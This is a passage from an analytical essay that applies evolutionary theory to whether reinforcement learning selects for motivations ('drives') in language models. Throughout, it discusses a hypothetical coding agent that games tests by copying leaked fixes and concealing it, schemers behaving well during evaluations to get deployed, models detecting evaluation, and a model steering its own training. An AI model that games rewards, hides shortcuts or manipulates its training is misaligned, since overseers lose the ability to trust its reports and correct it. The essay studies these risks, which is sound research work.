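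Riché and colleagues see an opportunity here as well as a danger, because developers can change the motive behind a rewarded action without working against the reward, as they would have to if they forbade the action. Developers could use prompts that change how the model understands a shortcut, discard attempts that show unwanted reasoning, or give the model a way to report a broken task. Some evidence suggests that the accompanying motive matters. In one experiment, training on correct solutions still made a model cheat more, because the accompanying reasoning focused on exploits. But Riché and colleagues concede that no result so far cleanly separates the effect of exploring motives from that of exploring actions.

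Selection during training can help explain where drives come from, as well as how common they are. *Evolution and Natural Selection* separates these two kinds of explanation for biological variants and argues that selection has some part in both, although the early geneticist Hugo de Vries called it "only a sieve", which can remove variants but never make one. When selection makes a variant common, there are more individuals in which a further useful change can happen. Similarly, an agent that earns reward by looking up one fix will look things up more often, and so has more chances to discover a subtler leak.

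Drives may also differ in how much they make a model explore. A comment on *Physics of RL* suggests that explicit reasoning about reward could lead a model to effective strategies even if it is initially bad at getting reward. A model might also deliberately choose what to explore. Riché and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model produced well-rewarded attempts that expressed the motivations it preferred, so that training would reinforce them. Selection would still operate, but the model's choice of what to try would explain much of the outcome.

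### How credit reaches a drive

Once two drives are both active, one of them has to earn more than the other. The update rewards an attempt as a whole, so it isn't obvious how the credit gets divided. A simplified model helps. Suppose the coding agent can only copy a fix or try an honest repair, and each drive $k$ casts a vote $v_k$, which is positive if the drive favours copying and negative if it favours honesty. The drive's strength is $w_k$. The probability of copying is then

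$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \sum_k w_k v_k.$$

Applying the update rule for reinforcement learning to the strengths gives

$$\Delta w_k \propto \Psi\,(1-p)\,v_k \quad \text{(after copying)}, \qquad \Delta w_k \propto -\Psi\,p\,v_k \quad \text{(after an honest repair)},$$

where $\Psi$ is the advantage of the attempt. A drive gains strength when it voted for an action that did better than average or against one that did worse. It doesn't matter whether the vote changed the result.

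In the earlier example of 16 attempts, the agent copied a fix 4 times, so $p = 0.25$, and 3 of its 12 honest repairs passed. Suppose copying earns the reward, and the training-gaming drive votes $+1$ and the intended-task drive $-1$. The advantages then add up to 2.25 for the copies and −2.25 for the honest attempts. The training-gaming drive gains about 1.69 units of strength from the copies and 0.56 from the honest attempts, or 2.25 in all, and the intended-task drive loses as much. If copying instead earns nothing, and the training-gaming drive expects this, it also votes $-1$. The advantages then add up to −0.75 for the copies and 0.75 for the honest attempts, so each drive gains about 0.56 from the copies and 0.19 from the honest attempts, or 0.75 in all. This update makes honest repairs more likely without favouring the drive the developers wanted.

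In this simplified model, a reinforcement learning update strengthens the patterns that favoured the rewarded action, including any that did not help cause it. Mallen and Shlegeris's claim that reinforcement learning can "identify when the cognitive pattern was responsible" for a higher reward is therefore too strong for this model. Patterns that were not responsible are selected against only if they later favour an action that fails. So selection between two drives happens only on tasks where they favour different actions, however many tasks they agree on.

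Developers could separate motivations by scoring a model's computation instead of its behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris call this white-box selection. They warn that the available methods for reading a network's computations may not be robust enough to train against.

Real networks don't add up neat votes, and a drive's success depends heavily on the rest of the network. For example, an intended-task drive will do badly in a network that is poor at repairing programs. O'Connor describes a similar case from biology, Godfrey-Smith's idea that cells became less Darwinian when they joined into many-celled bodies. Only the cells that produce eggs or sperm have descendants in the next generation, so a cell's prospects came to depend mostly on its place in the body and much less on its own traits. If the same is true of drives, comparing them one at a time will be a poor way to predict which will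 grow.

### When noise swamps the difference

Even a real difference in reward may be too small to matter. In biology luck always affects who has offspring, and small populations average it out badly. *Fruit of Preterition*, a post that applies ideas from natural selection to agency, gives the usual rule of thumb. *Fruit of Preterition* considers one type whose fitness is $1+s$ while all the others have fitness 1. Selection will reliably notice the difference only if

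$$|s|\,N_e \geq 1,$$

where $N_e$ is the effective size of the population. An advantage of 1 per cent therefore needs a population of at least about 100. Below that, the better type's share wanders up and down more or less at random.

The post leaves neural networks for later, and it isn't clear what $N_e$ would be in one. But the training program has a similar problem, because it estimates how good an action is from a limited number of attempts. Suppose attempts led by one drive succeed 51 per cent of the time and attempts led by another succeed 50 per cent of the time. With 8 attempts of each kind, chance alone typically moves the measured gap by about 25 percentage points, so the real gap of 1 point is too small to detect. With about 12,500 of each, the typical error falls to about 0.6 points. If one drive leads only 250 of those 25,000 attempts, the error rises to about 3 points.

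Luck tends to cancel out over many updates, as long as the real advantage stays the same from one batch to the next. A smaller learning rate also helps, because the model trains on more batches before its drives change much. So a small but steady advantage can decide the outcome of a long run, while one that appears only on a few rare tasks probably won't. However, each lucky or unlucky batch also changes the weights from which the next batch starts.

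### Whether a drive carries over

Lewontin's last condition concerns the resemblance between parents and offspring, and a drive has neither. The closest equivalent is to compare a drive before and after training, though whether natural selection can occur without reproduction is disputed. Researchers could try to measure whether a drive's content and influence after an update resemble what they were before.

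To measure this, researchers could choose situations in which the drives would favour different actions. They would remove a drive from an early checkpoint, record how the model's choices shift in each situation, and then repeat the process with a later checkpoint. The pattern of shifts indicates the drive's content, and the overall size of the shifts is its influence. Godfrey-Smith requires only that parents and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. So a drive's content would count as heritable if its later pattern resembled its earlier pattern more than it resembled the earlier patterns of other drives. Influence would count as heritable if, across many drives or many training runs, the drives that were more influential at the early checkpoint tended to be more influential at the later one.

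To test the later checkpoint, the researchers have to find the drive again. Removing the same weights as before would work only if the drive hasn't moved. They could instead look for whatever now produces the old behaviour, but then they are bound to find a resemblance. A fair test would have to locate the drive on some tasks and check its content on others.

The length of time over which resemblance is measured also matters, because one update changes so little that nearly everything in the network resembles itself afterwards. Suppose the correlation between a drive's pattern before and after an update is 0.9999, and that successive changes are unrelated. The correlation falls to about 0.90 after 1,000 updates and about 0.37 after 10,000. If the drive needs 10,000 updates to gain much influence, the pattern that has gained influence by the end is mostly different from the original one.

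Updates made for other tasks are the most likely cause of such drift. In a batch of 1,568 prompts, very few may involve a given drive, but the program adds the effects of all the prompts together and changes the weights once. Suppose the intended-task drive relies on the network's representation of what a developer wants. The same batches include thousands of factual questions, which the grader marks against an answer key. These questions might gradually turn that representation into one of what the key contains. The drive would then favour whatever matches the tests, even though no honest repair had lost out to a copied one and no rival drive had gained.

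Riché and colleagues expect this kind of drift. They argue that a model's character may not survive reinforcement learning, because that stage can now match or exceed pre-training in computing power and uses very different data. The argument is plausible, but they don't measure how much a model's character changes. Character may still be somewhat stable, because reinforcement learning visibly changes only a minority of the weights and developers can penalise a model for straying from its starting point, although Riché and colleagues note that this penalty may reduce the model's capability.

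Outside updates can also cancel selection while leaving the content of the drives intact. Suppose leaks in the coding tasks strengthen the training-gaming drive a little in every batch, while training on conversations weakens it by the same amount. The two drives still differ in success and keep their content, but there is no net change, as with the four large and small animals, so a forecast based on the coding rewards alone would be wrong.

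So drives can meet Lewontin's conditions, but only if the model expresses them, they lead to different actions often enough for the difference in reward to outweigh the noise, and they stay recognisable long enough for one to overtake the other. A short training run on many similar tasks may well meet all these requirements, but a long run on a wide mixture of tasks, which is how the leading companies train their models, is much less likely to. The claim that training selects for a drive is therefore about a particular run, and the rewards alone are not enough to establish it.

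### When developers choose among models

Developers also select more literally. They train several versions of a model or save many checkpoints, test them, and keep the ones they like. Mallen and Shlegeris call this developer iteration and think earlier discussions paid too little attention to it. Developers may judge a model by its test results, its written reasoning, its behavior in traps that tempt it to misbehave, and the impression it makes on people who work with it.

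Trained models are easy to count as members of a population, and they have parents. Copying a model's file reproduces every weight exactly. If a company picks one checkpoint and starts three new training runs from it, the resulting models will differ, but they will probably resemble that checkpoint more than they resemble models descended from a rejected one. People make this choice on purpose, but Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical importance in the distinction between natural and artificial selection. He does insist that culling is only part of the process. A company that releases one of five checkpoints, deletes the rest and builds nothing further on the one it released has culled a population without starting a new generation.

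This selection can work against the effect of reward in training. A reward-seeker, for example, may fail a test in which developers offer a high reward for doing harm. Mallen and Shlegeris describe this as a double bind for unwanted motivations, because what earns reward in training may lead developers to reject the model. Schemers are less likely to be caught, because they want to be deployed and so have a reason to behave well in the tests. The developers' choice may therefore favour the motivations they intended or those that best imitate them, depending on how good the tests are.

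The tests often cover too few situations to distinguish checkpoints that behave similarly. Suppose one checkpoint misbehaves in 5 per cent of situations and another in 7 per cent. If developers try each in 200 situations, the typical error in the measured difference is about 2.4 percentage points, which is larger than the actual 2-point difference. Running more tests reduces this error, but developers who keep adjusting their training until the results improve can end up with a model that has merely learned to do well on tests. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which became better at noticing when it was being evaluated.

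Developers choose among few checkpoints over few generations, and they can only choose whole models. If they prefer a checkpoint for its coding ability, they also get all its drives. They depend on gradient descent to supply the variation among checkpoints, as the immune system depends on having the right cell before an infection arrives. If every checkpoint contains a training-gaming drive, choosing among them can't remove it, but can favour the checkpoint in which the drive is hardest to detect.

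## Whether selection needs reproduction and a population

A drive stays in the network and gains or loses influence from update to update, but it does not reproduce. Whether this can count as selection depends on how much of the biological process selection requires, and philosophers of biology disagree about that.

### Culling

Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* describes a population with two types of individual, A and B. None of them reproduce, and over some period more of the Bs die because they are worse at fighting off disease. Type A becomes more common because of a real difference in ability, but it isn't obvious that this is evolution by natural selection.

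One argument that culling alone counts as selection appeals to the textbook definition of evolution as change in gene frequencies, since culling changes them. The usual reply is that the change must happen across generations, so we must wait for the survivors to breed. But Godfrey-Smith asks which survivors we should wait for, since generations overlap in most species. In another of his cases, every individual splits into exactly two offspring, but type A splits every day and type B every two days. Each has the same number of offspring, yet after four days one A has become 16 and one B has become only 4. Growth per unit of time predicts the outcome, and we can ask how fast a drive's influence grows without counting any offspring.

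Godfrey-Smith's final definition still requires different rates of reproduction, which excludes culling. He presents this as a decision about where to draw the line in a grey area, so it is a weak reason to deny that drives undergo selection. A better reason to care about reproduction is that culling can make disease resistance common but can't make anyone more resistant than the most resistant individual already was.

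### Persistence instead of offspring

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argues that persisting can matter as much as reproducing. His example is the quaking aspen, which Papale (2021) discusses at length in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*. A grove with a single root system can live for thousands of years by sending up new trunks. Some parts of the grove do better than others, so the grove changes over time even though the grove as a whole never has offspring.

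Papale objects that things that persist without reproducing will all eventually disappear, usually before they can accumulate many useful changes. The aspen avoids this because each new trunk grows out of older growth and can share its distinctive traits, but that means the trunks are reproducing. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar point about an old oak. A mutation at the growing tip of a branch passes to the later cells of that branch, so every branch is a separate lineage. The aspen therefore shows that selection can happen inside one organism, but not that it can happen without reproduction.

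Bourrat (2014), in *From survivors to replicators*, starts with things that don't reproduce. When granite weathers, the feldspar and mica turn to clay while the quartz grains last, which is why most beaches are sandy. Bourrat calls such things survivors and what happens to them weak selection. He then uses simulations to find out what reproduction adds.

In a simulation, each of 5,000 individuals is randomly assigned a fixed chance, between 0 and 99 per cent, of surviving each time step. The population soon dies out. Adding one individual that can reproduce, but whose offspring cannot, only delays extinction to about step 700. If even a small share of offspring, at most 20 per cent, inherit the ability to reproduce, the population recovers to its full size by about step 100. But the individuals with the highest survival rates level off at about 5 per cent of the population, because offspring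 get their survival rates at random. When offspring inherit survival rates as well, the individuals with the highest rates quickly take over.

In selection, reproduction replaces individuals that die and keeps a record of which ones did well. A network may not need offspring for either purpose. When a drive fades, the weights behind it remain available for other uses, and the weights also carry the record of what earned reward.

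Charbonneau (2014) makes the general version of this argument in *Populations without Reproduction*. Reproduction consists of multiplication, which makes new members, and inheritance, which makes them resemble earlier ones. Selection needs only the effects that these have on the whole population, which Charbonneau calls generation and memory. Suppose a researcher synthesizes bacteria that can't divide, exposes them to a poison, and records the proportions of each variant among the survivors in a spreadsheet. The researcher then synthesizes a new batch in those proportions and repeats the process. The most resistant variant ends up dominating, even though none of the bacteria reproduce.

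Reinforcement learning looks a lot like this if the model's outputs correspond to the bacteria and its weights to the spreadsheet. But the weights can also produce outputs unlike any earlier ones, which the spreadsheet can't.

Papale replaces heredity in Lewontin's recipe with memory, a correlation between the current mix of types in a population and the earlier mix. Minimal selection requires only memory and variation that affects fitness, and it is enough to explain why a type becomes more common. To explain adaptations, Papale adds regeneration, the capacity of a population to maintain or increase its size by any process that makes new members. These members need not have identifiable parents. In one model that Papale cites, young animals pick up microbes at random from a pool to which many earlier animals contributed. Animals with more helpful microbes contribute more to the next pool,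 so helpful combinations spread even though no combination has a particular parent.

### A population of one

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) also drops the requirement for a population. Arthur proposes cumulative selection, a random search that builds on its earlier successes, to explain how a single aspen grove, or the Earth's whole system of life and environment, could become well adapted without rivals or offspring.

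Arthur illustrates this with what the paper calls the lottery model, based on examples from Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Karen Neander. Imagine a lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, which opens at METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. If you spin every wheel afresh at each guess, the average number of guesses you need is

$$b^L = 26^{23} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{32},$$

where $b$ is the number of letters and $L$ the number of wheels. At one guess a second, this takes about $10^{25}$ years.

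Now suppose each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter. Let $p$ be the chance that a spin gets a given wheel right, here 1/26. If the wheels have to come right in order from left to right, the average is

$$\frac{L}{p} - (L-1) = 576$$

guesses, or about ten minutes. The main term is $L/p$, and the small correction allows for lucky guesses that get several wheels right at once. If the wheels can come right in any order, the average is roughly $(\ln L + 0.577)/p$, or 97 guesses. The ordered search represents changes that work only once others are in place, as in the puzzle of turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time through real words. Arthur expects most real cases to fall between the two.

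All this takes only one lock. Keeping what works matters far more than the size of the population, because a purely random search gains little from more locks. A billion locks with a billion guesses each would probably match only about 12 letters.

The search fails if it keeps too little. Suppose a correct wheel has a chance $\nu$ of spinning again at each guess, and a wrong wheel has a chance $\mu$. For wheels that can come right in any order, Arthur calculates an error threshold of

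$$\nu_c = \frac{\mu}{(b-1)(L-1)}.$$

In the lock every wrong wheel spins each time, so $\mu = 1$ and the threshold is 1 in 550. At that rate all 23 letters are right about 36 per cent of the time in the long run. At rates well above it, the lock almost never shows the whole phrase. The threshold falls as $L$ grows, because there are more parts that can go wrong.

Arthur generalizes the model into three conditions for cumulative selection on the features of some entity:

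1. The features vary randomly over time.
2. Some states of the entity persist longer than others.
3. The rate of variation does not exceed the error threshold.

Lewontin's recipe is then a special case, in which the entity is a whole population and its state is a list of its members' traits. The conditions exclude what Neander calls a progressive sieve. If you pour beads through finer and finer meshes, only the smallest reach the bottom, but the finest mesh alone would give the same result. No new kind of bead ever appears.

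### Are gradient steps random?

Arthur uses neural networks as an example of cumulative selection. The entity is the network, its features are the parameters (mainly the weights), and its state is their current values. Arthur writes that the update equation "induces random variation in the parameters". States far from the best one have larger gradients and so change more, while states near it are more persistent. The learning rate limits the variation and has to be small. Arthur concludes that training performs cumulative selection on the parameters, but makes no claim about motivations or any other larger part of a network.

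The claim about random variation is mostly wrong. An update follows the gradient, and as Arthur says, the random part is the choice of training examples. If every update used all the examples, nothing in it would be random, and training could still improve the network. The lock, by contrast, would never open without the random spins. Gradient descent is more like a lock with an arrow beside each wheel that points towards the right letter. You could open it without guessing in at most 25 turns, moving each wheel one letter per turn until it was right.

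Arthur also says learning is not always cumulative selection, because nobody learns French by speaking random gibberish to French people until they reply. Pre-training, where the right answer is always available, seems closer to French lessons than to the lock.

Reinforcement learning is more like selection, because the model's attempts involve chance and nothing in the process supplies the right answer. But the model's existing habits make some attempts much more likely than others, and the training program still calculates the change to the weights once it has the scores.

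Persistence also poses a problem, because small gradients don't guarantee good performance. In the basic scheme, a prompt on which all 16 attempts fail produces no change, just like one on which all 16 succeed, so a state that always fails can last as long as one that always succeeds.

Arthur's argument therefore fails to show that gradient descent is cumulative selection as Arthur defines it. Gradient descent could still be selection in another sense, since Godfrey-Smith does not require variation to be random.

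Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, also do not require reproduction, but they reject a population of one and require several configurations that exist at the same time, "not successive states of a single system". By this standard, a network's weights at update 1,000 do not compete with its weights at update 2,000, though two drives present at the same time might. They offer this as a way of describing persistence, not as a new cause of evolution.

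### The case for keeping lineages

In *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, a reply to Charbonneau and Papale, Zhang and Li (2025) accept that things can undergo weak selection without reproducing. But they deny that, at least in biology, selection can build complex adaptations, such as eyes, without lines of parents and offspring. They argue that the looser accounts are both too liberal and too strict.

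The accounts are too broad because they count the synthesized bacteria as a case of selection. Those bacteria vary, and the researcher supplies memory and regeneration, but no batch descends from the one before. Zhang and Li compare this to someone who seems to swim well only because other people are moving her from underwater.

Zhang and Li use an example to argue that the accounts are too strict. In a population that is half black and half white, each black individual has three offspring of its own colour and each white individual has one, so the next generation is 75 per cent black. This is plainly natural selection. But Papale says that memory is stronger when successive states are more similar, and these two states are quite different. The population therefore seems to have less memory the faster selection works.

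This second charge is a good objection to Papale's definition but not to the idea behind it. If we instead compared the new generation with what we would expect from the parents' breeding success, memory would be perfect. The objection also makes little difference to networks, because one update barely changes the mix of drives.

The charge of being too liberal is harder to answer. A drive doesn't make anything, and the training program does all the scoring and rewriting, much like the researcher with the spreadsheet. Zhang and Li don't object to artificial selection itself, and they accept pigeon breeding because pigeons still come from pigeons. A drive falls between these two cases. Each update only slightly changes the weights that carry it, so it has a continuity with its past that the bacteria lack, but a grain of quartz also has this kind of continuity.

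Zhang and Li's discussion of animals and their microbes raises another difficulty. They say the parts of a unit of selection should share its fate, and microbes that can live elsewhere do not share their host's fate. The coding agent's training-gaming drive probably relies on a skill at reading test files, which the intended-task drive also uses. If the training-gaming drive faded, that skill could survive and even improve.

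### What a motivation would count as

Zhang and Li limit their argument to biology, and Arthur discusses weights rather than drives, so the verdicts below apply most of these accounts to subjects they did not originally cover.

| Account | What a drive would be | Main condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Godfrey-Smith | A borderline case, like culling | Growth in influence would have to resemble reproduction |
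| Bouchard | Part of a lasting whole, like a trunk in a grove | Drives must persist at different rates |
| Bourrat | A survivor under weak selection | Drives must persist at different rates |
| Charbonneau | A unit only if training keeps making new drives | New drives must reflect which earlier ones succeeded |
| Papale | A member of a population under minimal selection | Adaptations also require regeneration |
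| Thomas and colleagues | One of several competing configurations | Drives must be distinct and exist side by side |
| Arthur | A feature of the network, like a camera setting | Gradient steps are mostly not random |
| Zhang and Li | At most a case of weak selection | Drives have no offspring |

Regeneration is the most uncertain entry. Training might assemble new drives from the network's existing skills, as the young animals assemble their microbes from a shared pool. On Papale's account, that could count as regeneration even though no drive has a parent. But if updates only strengthen or weaken existing drives, then drives are more like grains of quartz, because nothing replaces the ones that disappear.

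A forecaster who thinks the coding agent already has both drives needs only weak selection to argue that the training-gaming drive will gain influence. A forecaster who predicts that training will turn a crude interest in passing tests into an elaborate plan to deceive the grader must also explain how new and more complicated drives arise, whether by regeneration or by updates that build them directly.

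## Replicators, vehicles and interactors in a trained network

When a fast deer escapes a wolf, its body does the running, but its fawns inherit its genes. Natural selection usually involves one thing that interacts with the environment and another that passes to the next generation. Training has a similar division, since the tests run on the coding agent's repair while the update changes the weights of the network that wrote it. Biologists have terms for these roles, which we can use to ask which of them a drive could fill.

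### Four questions under one name

Richard Dawkins introduced the replicator and the vehicle in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He later defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). A gene is the usual example. Successful replicators last a long time, leave many copies and copy accurately, which Dawkins called longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity. A gene lasts as information, since no single molecule of DNA survives for long. A vehicle is a fairly separate thing, such as a deer, that houses replicators and helps preserve and spread them.

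The philosopher David Hull thought "vehicle" suggested too strongly that genes ride around inside bodies. He proposed "interactor" instead, meaning anything that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole in a way that makes some replicators leave more copies than others. A deer is an interactor, and a beehive or a single gene can be one too. Hull also narrowed "replicator" to things that pass on their structure directly when they replicate.

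James Griesemer proposed a further term, the reproducer, because copying requires only that the copy resemble the original. A photocopy resembles the original but contains none of its paper. A reproducer's offspring starts as a material part of its parent and has to develop before it can reproduce, as an animal grows from an egg.

Elisabeth Lloyd, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on units of selection and is herself a party to the dispute, argues that biologists have been asking four questions under one name:

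1. What interacts with the environment as a whole?
2. What passes on its structure, by copying or reproduction?
3. What benefits in the long run?
4. What shows the adaptations that selection produces?

Most biologists would say that the deer interacts with the environment and shows the adaptations, while its genes pass on their structure. Dawkins adds that the genes benefit, because they survive as copies after bodies die, and he treats what benefits as the question that matters. So two biologists can agree about everything that happens in the herd and still name different units of selection.

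Lloyd also distinguishes two meanings of "adaptation". One is a selection-product adaptation, such as the dark colour of peppered moths, which already existed but became more common in industrial conditions. The other is an engineering adaptation, such as the new beak shapes that Darwin's finches evolved to suit particular seeds. A drive that training only made more influential would be like the moths' colour, and an elaborate new plan to deceive the grader would be like the finches' beaks.

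### What meets the reward

A network in training has at least five candidates for the roles of replicator, vehicle and interactor: single weights, circuits, drives, sampled outputs and the whole model. Circuits are groups of connected weights that do one job together, such as matching brackets. Sampled outputs are the attempts that the model produces during training.

| Candidate | Meets the reward as a whole? | Copied in training? | Outlasts the update? | Could show an adaptation? |
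|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight | No | Only along with all the others | Yes, slightly changed | Hardly |
| Circuit | No | Only along with the whole network | Usually | Yes |
| Drive | Only through outputs | Only along with the whole network | Perhaps | Yes |
| Sampled output | Yes | No | No | Yes, briefly |
| Whole model | When developers test it | Yes, exactly | Yes, slightly changed | Yes |

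The sampled output is the best candidate for the interactor. The tests run on the finished repair as a unit, and a drive can affect the result only by affecting the repair. But the repair isn't a vehicle, because it doesn't contain the weights. It is more like a spider's web, which Dawkins counted as part of the spider's phenotype (its observable traits) because a gene can affect its own survival through a web as well as through a leg. The weights similarly affect their own future through the repairs they produce.

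The scoring partly determines what interacts as a whole. If the training program scored each command separately, the commands would be the interactors, and a sensible first step could earn credit even if the attempt later failed. Changing the unit of selection can have large effects. Lloyd describes how chicken breeders had struggled to get even 1 per cent more eggs by choosing the best hens, because the hens fought and many died. When the breeders instead chose whole groups of hens that got along, production rose by up to 60 per cent in six generations. Similarly, developers who choose among finished models make the model the interactor, and they may notice faults that don't show up in any single repair.

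### Whether training copies anything

Under Hull's definition, an interactor must make replication differential, so if training copies nothing, then strictly speaking the repair isn't an interactor either. Copies are hard to find in training, because the program discards the repairs after the update, and the update alters the existing weights without producing a second set.

Large training runs copy weights in one sense, because the program sends the latest version of the network to many machines, which produce attempts at the same time. But this copying is not differential, because every part of the network is copied equally often. If a thousand machines receive the network, there are a thousand copies of the training-gaming drive and a thousand of the intended-task drive, however much reward either has earned. The drives do differ in influence, but a drive's influence grows without any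 copying.

One reply is that the weights persist, so nothing needs to copy them. If the replicator is the information, as Dawkins held, it shouldn't matter whether the information survives in a series of copies or in one lasting record. Persistence would then supply longevity and fidelity, and fecundity would be the number of attempts in which a drive is active. If the training-gaming drive shapes 4 attempts out of 16 early in training and 6 out of 16 later, there are more instances of it, and the weights serve as the master copy. This comes close to what Godfrey-Smith calls a scaffolded reproducer, something that other machinery reproduces, such as a virus or a chromosome.

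The reply succeeds only if the same drive persists, and whether it does depends on how finely the drive is described. A drive described as "tries to pass the tests" may survive ten thousand updates intact, but may have changed a good deal if it is described by listing every situation in which it favours a shortcut. The entry on replication in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any parent and offspring look like copies under a coarse enough description, so the claim that replication has occurred is arbitrary without a principled way to choose the level of detail. For drives, that choice could depend on what is being forecast. Predicting whether the agent will cheat when nobody is checking requires a description that at least distinguishes wanting reward from wanting to do what developers like.

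The biologist George Williams defined a gene as any hereditary information that selection favours or disfavours at several or many times the rate at which it changes by itself. This older definition doesn't mention copies. A drive passes easily if reward raises its influence by 1 per cent per update while the same updates rewrite 0.01 per cent of its content. If its influence also rises by only 0.01 per cent per update, it fails, because training will have rewritten about half of it by the time its influence doubles. This seems the fairest of the tests for drives, since it only requires comparing two rates.

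Griesemer's concept of a reproducer, which requires a parent to pass material to a new individual, fits training badly. Each update preserves the network's material continuity but creates no new individual. Developers do create one when they duplicate a checkpoint, but the two files share no material. Godfrey-Smith thinks the demand for shared material is too strict anyway, because viruses reproduce without it. Griesemer has replied that the main requirement is that parents cause their offspring. On this looser reading, a checkpoint from which developers start several new runs is a reproducer, and each run is the development of one of its offspring. Changes to drives within a run would then count as development.

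Dawkins's distinction between germ-line genes and other genes is also useful at this scale. A germ-line gene can in principle have descendants without limit, unlike a gene in a skin cell. A drive is in the germ line if developers keep building on the checkpoint that contains it. If they release the model and never train it again, the drive is more like a gene in a skin cell.

### Benefiting from training and wanting to

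If we count whatever lasts as the beneficiary, then a drive benefits from training when it keeps its content and gains influence, whatever it motivates the model to do. A habit of closing brackets can benefit in this sense, although nothing in the habit represents training or reward. A schemer's drive, by contrast, motivates the model to choose actions because they will help the drive survive training. This is true even if training removes the drive the next day.

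Showing that training strengthens a drive does not show that it is a training-gaming drive. A drive that benefits from reward is easily confused with a drive for reward because the two phrases sound alike. Dawkins's phrase "the selfish gene" caused similar confusion.

### Linked genes and shared weights

Genes close together on a chromosome tend to pass to offspring together. Paired chromosomes break and swap segments as eggs and sperm form (crossing-over), but a break seldom falls between close neighbours. Geneticists use the term linkage disequilibrium when particular versions of two genes occur together more often than they would by chance. A useless gene can then spread because it sits beside a useful one. Strongly linked genes don't behave as separate units in reproduction, so some biologists wanted to track whole sets of chromosomes instead of single genes, as Lloyd notes in the Stanford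 Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Dawkins thought that whole chromosomes would be the replicators in a species that reproduced sexually but never swapped segments between them. Where a species has no sex at all, he was willing to count its complete set of genes as one replicator. Training has nothing like crossing-over, since no update moves the training-gaming drive from one network into another with a different set of drives. By Dawkins's reasoning, the complete set of weights would be the replicator, and a drive would be a fragment of it.

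Gradient descent does have a way to treat drives separately, because each weight has its own slope. This works less well when drives share weights. Suppose the training-gaming drive has strength $a = u + c$ and the intended-task drive has strength $b = v + c$. Here $c$ comes from weights behind a skill that both need, such as reading test files, while $u$ and $v$ come from weights that only one of them uses. Let $g_a$ and $g_b$ be the amounts by which expected reward rises for each unit of strength added to the two drives. The slope for $c$ is $g_a + g_b$, so an update with learning rate $\alpha$ gives

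$$\Delta a = \alpha(2g_a + g_b), \qquad \Delta b = \alpha(g_a + 2g_b).$$

If $g_a = 1$ and $g_b = -0.4$, the training-gaming drive gains $1.6\alpha$. The intended-task drive gains $0.2\alpha$, even though strengthening it lowers the reward. A researcher who saw both drives growing therefore couldn't infer that the rewards favoured both. The $1.4\alpha$ difference between the gains comes entirely from the weights the drives don't share.

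A weight shared by two drives is more like a gene with several effects (pleiotropy) than like a pair of linked genes. Linked genes are separate pieces of DNA that crossing-over can eventually pull apart, whereas a shared weight is a single number. A better match for linkage would be two drives that share no weights but are usually active in the same attempts, so that the update reinforces both. Developers could separate those drives by adding tasks on which only one of them is active. More varied tasks would not split a shared weight, though they might lead the network to develop separate weights for each drive. How much the circuits in real networks overlap has to be measured by experiment.

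### The bookkeeping objection

A forecaster might calculate how much reward a drive earns on average and call this its fitness. Elliott Sober and Richard Lewontin objected to a similar procedure in genetics in 1982. One can always calculate a gene's fitness by averaging over the bodies that carry it. But if the gene's effect differs from body to body, they argued, this average may record the outcome of selection without identifying its cause.

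The sickle-cell gene illustrates this. Everyone has two copies of the gene concerned, and each may be the normal version, A, or the sickle version, S. People with one of each (AS) resist malaria, while people with two sickle copies (SS) have severe anaemia. Take the fitness of AA people as 0.9, of AS people as 1.0 and of SS people as 0.2, and let $q$ be the share of S among all copies of the gene. If people mate at random, an S has another S for a partner with probability $q$ and an A with probability $1-q$. The average fitnesses of the two versions are

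$$w_S = (1-q)(1.0) + q(0.2), \qquad w_A = (1-q)(0.9) + q(1.0).$$

When S makes up 1 per cent of the copies, S has a fitness of about 0.99 and A about 0.90, so S spreads. At 50 per cent, S has a fitness of 0.6 and A has 0.95, so S declines. The two fitnesses are equal when $1 - 0.8q = 0.9 + 0.1q$, which gives $q = 1/9$, and the frequency of S settles there.

These round numbers are realistic. The University of Washington's *Evolutionary Genetics (Genome 453) Homework 3 Key* uses West African data from Cavalli-Sforza and Bodmer, and one of its tables gives fitnesses of 0.8975, 1.0000 and 0.1977. Another table covers nearly 31,000 people and only these two versions of the gene. In that table, the predicted share of S among the copies is about 10 per cent, and the observed share is about 9 per cent.

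Among 810 babies in a population that has reached this balance, an average of 640 are AA, 160 are AS and 10 are SS. If fitness is the chance of growing up, 576, 160 and 2 of them survive. Seventy-two children die, and some were much more likely to die than others because of their genes, yet S still makes up one in nine copies of the gene among the survivors. In a record of gene frequencies alone, the two versions would appear equally fit, with no sign of selection. Sober and Lewontin concluded that in such cases selection acts on the pairs, since S has no uniform effect.

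A person's other genes can matter just as much, and a second gene can turn sickle-cell carriers' large survival advantage into a disadvantage. Hedrick (2012), in *Resistance to malaria in humans*, uses Kenyan data that also cover alpha-thalassaemia, a variant of a different gene that gives some protection against malaria by itself. Among people without this variant, relative survival was 1 for sickle-cell carriers and 0.55 for AA people. Among people with two copies of it, relative survival was 0.55 for sickle-cell carriers and 0.70 for AA people.

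### When a drive depends on its companions

Drives don't come in pairs as genes do, so Hedrick's case is the closer parallel. Suppose the coding agent also has a candour drive, which leads it to report how it made a repair. When the training-gaming drive leads an attempt and the candour drive is inactive, the agent copies a fix, doesn't report it and receives an average reward of 0.8. When the candour drive is also active, the agent admits the copying and the developers give it no reward. Honest repairs receive 0.5 whether or not the candour drive is active.

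If the candour drive is active in a share $c$ of attempts, whichever drive is leading, the training-gaming drive earns $0.8(1-c)$ on average. This equals the 0.5 for honest work when $c$ is 3/8. The training-gaming drive then has no average advantage, but it still makes a large difference to every attempt it leads, adding 0.3 in five cases out of eight and subtracting 0.5 in the other three.

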